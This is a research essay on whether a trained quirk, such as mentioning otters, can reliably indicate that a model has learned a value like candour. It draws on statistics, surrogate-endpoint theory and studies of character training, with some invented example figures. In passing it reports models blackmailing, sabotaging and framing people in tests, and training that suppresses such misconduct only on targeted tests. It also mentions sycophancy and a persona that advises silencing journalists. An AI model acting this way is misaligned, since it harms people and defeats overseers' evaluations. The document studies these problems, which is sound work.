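| Documents (all figures invented) | Run A | Run B | Run C |
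|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15%, 32% | 20%, 26% | 25%, 32% |
| 10,000 | 35%, 48% | 40%, 54% | 45%, 48% |
| 50,000 | 55%, 72% | 60%, 66% | 65%, 72% |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the otter quirk and candour is 0.96, but within each row it is exactly zero. Larger corpora raised both traits, so the overall correlation supports premise 3 less than it appears to. A developer who already knew the corpus size would learn nothing more about candour from measuring the quirk.

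Statisticians can adjust for a common cause with a partial correlation. If *o* is the otter rate, *c* is candour and *s* is the logarithm of the corpus size, then

*r*(*o*, *c* given *s*) = [*r*(*o*, *c*) − *r*(*o*, *s*) *r*(*c*, *s*)] / √{[1 − *r*(*o*, *s*)²] [1 − *r*(*c*, *s*)²]}

Here *r*(*o*, *s*) is 0.970 and *r*(*c*, *s*) is 0.985. Their product is 0.956, the same as the correlation between otters and candour, so the partial correlation is zero.

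The adjustment works well here because both invented traits rise linearly with *s*, which real traits may not do. Dhoot and colleagues found that the amount of training was among the strongest influences on how cautious their models became, but the timing differed between model families. The Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens and then became much more cautious, while the Qwen models improved early and levelled off. If the otter quirk rose early and candour rose late in the same model, a linear adjustment could leave a false correlation or hide a real one.

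Comparing models trained on the same amount of data is safer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* did this for a different question. It first found that models with emergent misalignment held their new outlook more firmly than models trained to play a character, but the cause might have been the amount of training. The researchers therefore trained new character models on the same number of examples as the misaligned ones, first 4,000 and then 7,049. The misaligned models still defended their answers more often when challenged, so the amount of data did not explain the difference.

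A higher learning rate, a larger model or better-written documents could raise both traits, just as a larger corpus could. A correlation produced in this way is still useful as a check on the training run. If a model trained on 50,000 documents mentioned otters in only 15% of its replies, the developer might discover that most of the documents had never loaded. But the developer would have no reason to think that the rate of otter mentions carried any information about candour beyond what it showed about the training run.

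### From one value to sixty-six

There is better evidence on how values affect one another. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Claude's constitution, trained a separate model on each of 49 of them, and measured the effect on all 66. They repeated this with four base models and two training methods.

The tests were scenarios in which two values recommend different actions and the model must choose. A judge model scored how well each choice fitted the value in question. Let *a* be a model's average score on value *v*₂ before training, and *a*′ its score after training on value *v*₁. The effect of one value on the other is

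*G*(*v*₁, *v*₂) = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if *a*′ ≥ *a*

*G*(*v*₁, *v*₂) = (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if *a*′ < *a*

In an invented entry, *v*₁ is candour and *v*₂ is patience. If the model's patience score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, then *G* = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so training on candour closed a quarter of the gap between the original score and 1. If the score falls to 0.45, then *G* = −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25, so the model lost a quarter of its original score. For a rise, *G* has the same formula as *U* but uses the model before training as the baseline, so it includes any side effect of finetuning itself.

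Liu and colleagues then tried to predict *G* without training the models. They turned each value into a list of numbers in several ways and checked whether pairs of values with similar lists had larger effects on each other. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Lists based on written descriptions of the values scored only 0.05. Lists based on a model's internal activations, recorded while it processed replies for and against each value, scored up to 0.45. The highest achievable score was about 0.89 rather than 1, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects of training are not. For example, training a model to be candid might increase its patience more than training it to be patient increases its candour.

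This is a reason not to judge which traits belong together from their descriptions. A developer who picks otters as a quirk because nothing in their description suggests honesty is using roughly the method that scored 0.05. Activations would be a better guide, though a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. In addition, all 66 traits were values, so the study didn't include any pairs of a quirk and a value.

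Liu and colleagues also trained 64 models on random sets of six values each. They then inserted a reply that went against the values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to its values afterwards. Models did this more reliably when the values in their set had similar activations, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' written descriptions had no clear relation to the result. This suggests that a model holds a set of traits more firmly if it already represents them as alike. A model probably doesn't represent otters and candour as alike at first, but training on documents about an assistant with both traits might make its representations of them more similar. A developer could measure this by comparing the activations for the two traits before and after training.

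Values can also rise together because of a largely unrelated side effect of training. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and found that this increased related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made models safer, but training on any of the values they tried also made models more validating and sycophantic. This could distort a comparison of the otter quirk with candour, because a careless test would count an agreeable assistant's apologies as admitted mistakes. Candour would then seem to increase with the quirk even if the model had only become more eager to please.

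### Adopting a persona without its values

A model can take on a persona's name and voice without changing its conduct. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie. They induced the personas in three models, mostly through system prompts or examples in the prompt and in a few cases through finetuning. They then used 30 test items to produce two scores. Adoption depth measures whether the model claims to be the persona and keeps claiming this under pressure, and value drift measures how much its answers to value-laden questions change.

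GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort regardless of how the researchers had induced the persona. When they asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it refused to help if the persona came from examples in the prompt, but recommended turning the public against the journalists if a system prompt told it to be Voldemort.

Across all the combinations of model, persona and method, many models adopted a persona deeply with little or no drift in their values, but none drifted much without adopting the persona. If the same is true of trained characters, adoption is necessary but not sufficient for the values to change. A quirk that indicated adoption would then be weak evidence that the values had changed, and its absence would be stronger evidence that they had not changed much.

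There are several reasons not to rely on this pattern. The drift score measures almost only movement towards harm, so a model that became more candid would score near zero, as the one playing Curie did. Most scores come from only eight samples per test item. The researchers also tried to induce a persona in every model except the untouched ones, so it is not surprising that they found no drift without one. A model finetuned on harmful advice, with no persona in the data, might well have drifted.

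In an experiment on Gemini, Google DeepMind changed manner and conduct separately. The team had noticed that Gemini agreed too readily with deluded users. To test this, it had Gemini play a therapist while another model played a client whose delusions grew worse. The team suspected the chat examples used in training, many of which opened by validating the user's feelings, so it removed those examples and trained a new model. In another version, it removed examples that opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user.

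The new models' style changed as expected, with emotionally validating openings falling from 26% of replies to 20% and direct verdicts from 52% to 41%. However, Google DeepMind found that both models scored about as well on the delusion test as the one trained on all the examples, and all three scored much better than a model trained on none. Someone using validating openings as a marker for the training would have seen them fall by almost a quarter and wrongly expected the model's resistance to delusions to change too. The style changes were fairly small, though, and removing a habit more completely might have had a larger effect.

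### What sarcasm and humour do to conduct

Training a model's manner can also change conduct that nobody set out to train. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) used the 11 personas that Maiya and colleagues had trained on a small Qwen model, and scored each persona against all 11 personas' constitutions. The models answered moral dilemmas, and other models judged which of two answers better fitted a given constitution. The results use a scale like chess ratings, where a gain of 400 points means a tenfold higher underlying score.

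On average, training on a character raised the model's rating for that character by 156 points. The side effects were sometimes just as large. Training the model to be sarcastic raised its misalignment rating by 140 points, more than training on the misaligned character did (115). Every character except goodness lowered the model's goodness, even the loving one. The researchers suggest that Qwen's makers had already trained it to be good, so almost any further training risked making it less good.

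If a developer ranked these ten models by how much character they had acquired, a higher rank would not mean more goodness. But the ten characters were not meant to teach goodness, so the result isn't evidence against premise 3. It shows how a manner can affect a value that the documents don't support. The ratings also depend on the judges, and the researchers doubt that a misaligned model can judge misalignment well.

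*Context Awareness* tested the same personas in another way and found the opposite effect. It finetuned each one on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, which tends to cause emergent misalignment. The table shows how often the models then gave severely misaligned answers to general questions.

| Character training before the harmful advice | Severely misaligned answers (Qwen) |
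|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Misaligned | 6.0% |
| Sarcastic | 5.3% |
| Sycophantic | 4.8% |
| Humorous | 4.4% |

All 11 personas gave some protection on Qwen, including the poetic and mathematical ones. The same sarcastic model therefore looks worse than the original in one study and better in the other, depending on whether the test comes before or after the harmful advice. On Llama 3.1 8B, most personas were protective. The good and loving ones gave no severely misaligned answers, while the sarcastic one gave them 17.2% of the time.

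*Context Awareness* suggests that character training teaches a model to judge what kind of message it is dealing with, so that it treats bad advice in its training data as less of a guide to who it should be. A simpler explanation is that any extra training makes a model harder to change. The comparison model had received no extra training, so testing another model trained for just as long on ordinary chats would help decide between the two. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, character training delayed the harmful answers about equally with and without the rule against harm, which fits the simpler explanation.

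Suppose a developer trains an assistant to like otters and finds that it resists later harmful training. Liking otters and resisting harmful training would be correlated across models with and without the otter training, but the developer couldn't infer that the model had learned any values from the documents. Training the model in a humorous manner alone might have produced the same resistance, and might have made a different model less resistant.

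### A crossed test

A proper test has to separate what comes from a shared character from what comes from a shared corpus. The developer can do this by adding two more corpora of the same size to the joined and split sets of documents:

| Corpus | What the documents describe | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | One assistant mentions otters and admits mistakes | – |
| Split | Fern mentions otters; Alder admits mistakes | Both traits rise because some runs learn more from any corpus |
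| Quirk only | An assistant mentions otters | Otters make a model more candid by themselves |
| Values only | An assistant admits mistakes | Documents about candour make a model mention otters |

Where a trait is missing, the documents should have something neutral in its place. In half of the split runs, Fern and Alder should swap habits, in case the Assistant resembles one of them more closely. The developer then trains many models on each corpus, changing only the random seed, which affects things like document order. A control corpus with neither trait provides the baseline.

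If premise 3 is true, then among models trained on the joined corpus, those that mention otters more often should also admit more mistakes. Among models trained on the split corpus, this relation should be much weaker or absent. Compared with the control, the quirk-only models should be no more candid, and the values-only models should mention otters no more often.

If the two traits were as strongly correlated after training on the split corpus as on the joined one, the likely cause would be that some runs learned more of everything. If the quirk-only models became more candid, otters would have some other connection with candour, perhaps one from pretraining. The averages are less informative than the correlations, because the models trained on each corpus could average 60% on both traits whether or not the same models scored high on both.

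The test would require many models and many test replies from each, which may be why nobody has published one. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 29 models, and detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 after training on the joined corpus from a correlation of zero after training on the split corpus takes about 55 models per corpus. With only 200 replies per model, a true rate of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and models that differ only in their random seed may not differ by much more than that. Noise of this size would make a real correlation look weaker.

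An intervention would need fewer models and give stronger evidence. The cheese experiment tested whether raising a preference changed a value, and the developer could also test whether weakening a quirk weakens a value. After training models on the joined corpus, the developer could train some of them further on chats that contain no otters and no mistakes, until the otter habit fades, and train the others on similar chats that keep the otters. If candour fell only in the models that had lost the habit, and this didn't happen with models first trained on the split corpus, the link between the two traits would be more than a correlation.

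### When a marker can stand in for a value

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. A trial of a heart drug can take years to show whether the drug prevents deaths, so researchers may instead measure something quicker, such as blood pressure, which statisticians call a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out the conditions a surrogate must meet before it can replace the outcome that matters. The treatment must affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. A third, much stricter condition is that once researchers know the value of the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received must not help them predict the outcome any better.

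Let *Z* be the training a model received, *Q* its uptake of the quirk and *V* its uptake of the value. The strict condition is

P(*V* | *Q*, *Z*) = P(*V* | *Q*)

Correlation with an outcome is not enough to make a measure a reliable surrogate for it. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who took these drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo, because the drugs also did harm in another way.

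The nine invented models fail the same condition despite their correlation of 0.96. Suppose two more models both mention otters in half of their replies, but one was trained on 10,000 documents and the other on 50,000. Based on the pattern in the table, the developer should expect the first to admit about 50% of its mistakes and the second about 70%. The amount of training therefore still helps predict how often a model admits mistakes, even when the developer knows its otter rate.

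*It's Just a Small Weapon* reports a case in which a quirk failed to predict values. The character-trained models mostly kept their cheese preference through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, but they gave far more harmful answers afterwards. Two models that like Monterey Jack equally could therefore behave very differently, and one could tell them apart only by their training history.

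No quirk could satisfy the condition for every kind of training, because training can target the quirk or the values separately. The quirk-only corpus is designed to teach the otter quirk without candour, and the values-only corpus is designed to do the reverse. At best, a quirk might be a surrogate for values across training runs that always teach both traits through the same character and never reward or discourage either one separately. Later training on ordinary chats does not meet these requirements if it rewards candour and ignores the otter quirk.

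Even within the family, the condition may fail. Suppose premise 3 is true and both traits depend on a hidden quantity, the degree to which the model has taken on the character. The condition would hold if developers could measure that quantity directly, but an otter count is only a rough measure of it. Two models with the same count might still have taken on the character to different degrees, and details of their training could help to tell them apart. Statisticians have since proposed looser standards based on how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. A developer could reasonably use one of these, but would need to measure candour in many models before relying on the otter count in the next one.

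### Once developers tune training to the marker

Suppose a developer tries ten versions of the documents and keeps the one that produces the most otter comparisons. That version may have made the whole character more vivid, or it may just repeat the comparisons more often, leaving less room for stories in which the assistant admits a mistake. Selecting on the count rewards both equally, so the count becomes less informative about candour once the developer uses it to choose between versions. Similarly, ChatGPT mentioned goblins more often after a reward happened to favour them, but the increase didn't show how much of the Nerdy character had spread.

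This can happen even when the measure is a direct test of conduct. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on invented scenarios resembling their tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on carefully written responses cut the rate of misconduct on these tests from 22% to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. But the researchers report that this kind of training did not reduce misconduct on separate tests it had not targeted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

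Another dataset consisted of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice, so the AI has no opportunity to blackmail anyone. A model trained on three million tokens of these chats did as well on the original tests as one trained on the 85 million tokens of scenarios, and it did better on a broader assessment. Its low blackmail rate was more informative because the developers had not trained it on situations like those in the test.

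An otter count is more vulnerable than a blackmail test to being used to tune training, because it is only indirectly connected with conduct. To keep the count informative, a developer should choose documents, learning rates and checkpoints by other measures, and count the otters only after those choices are final. If the count then leads to changes in the training, the next version needs a new quirk. The developer needn't rewrite every document if the original writer model left a blank for the animal, provided that comparisons based on otters holding each other's paws still make sense for the new one.
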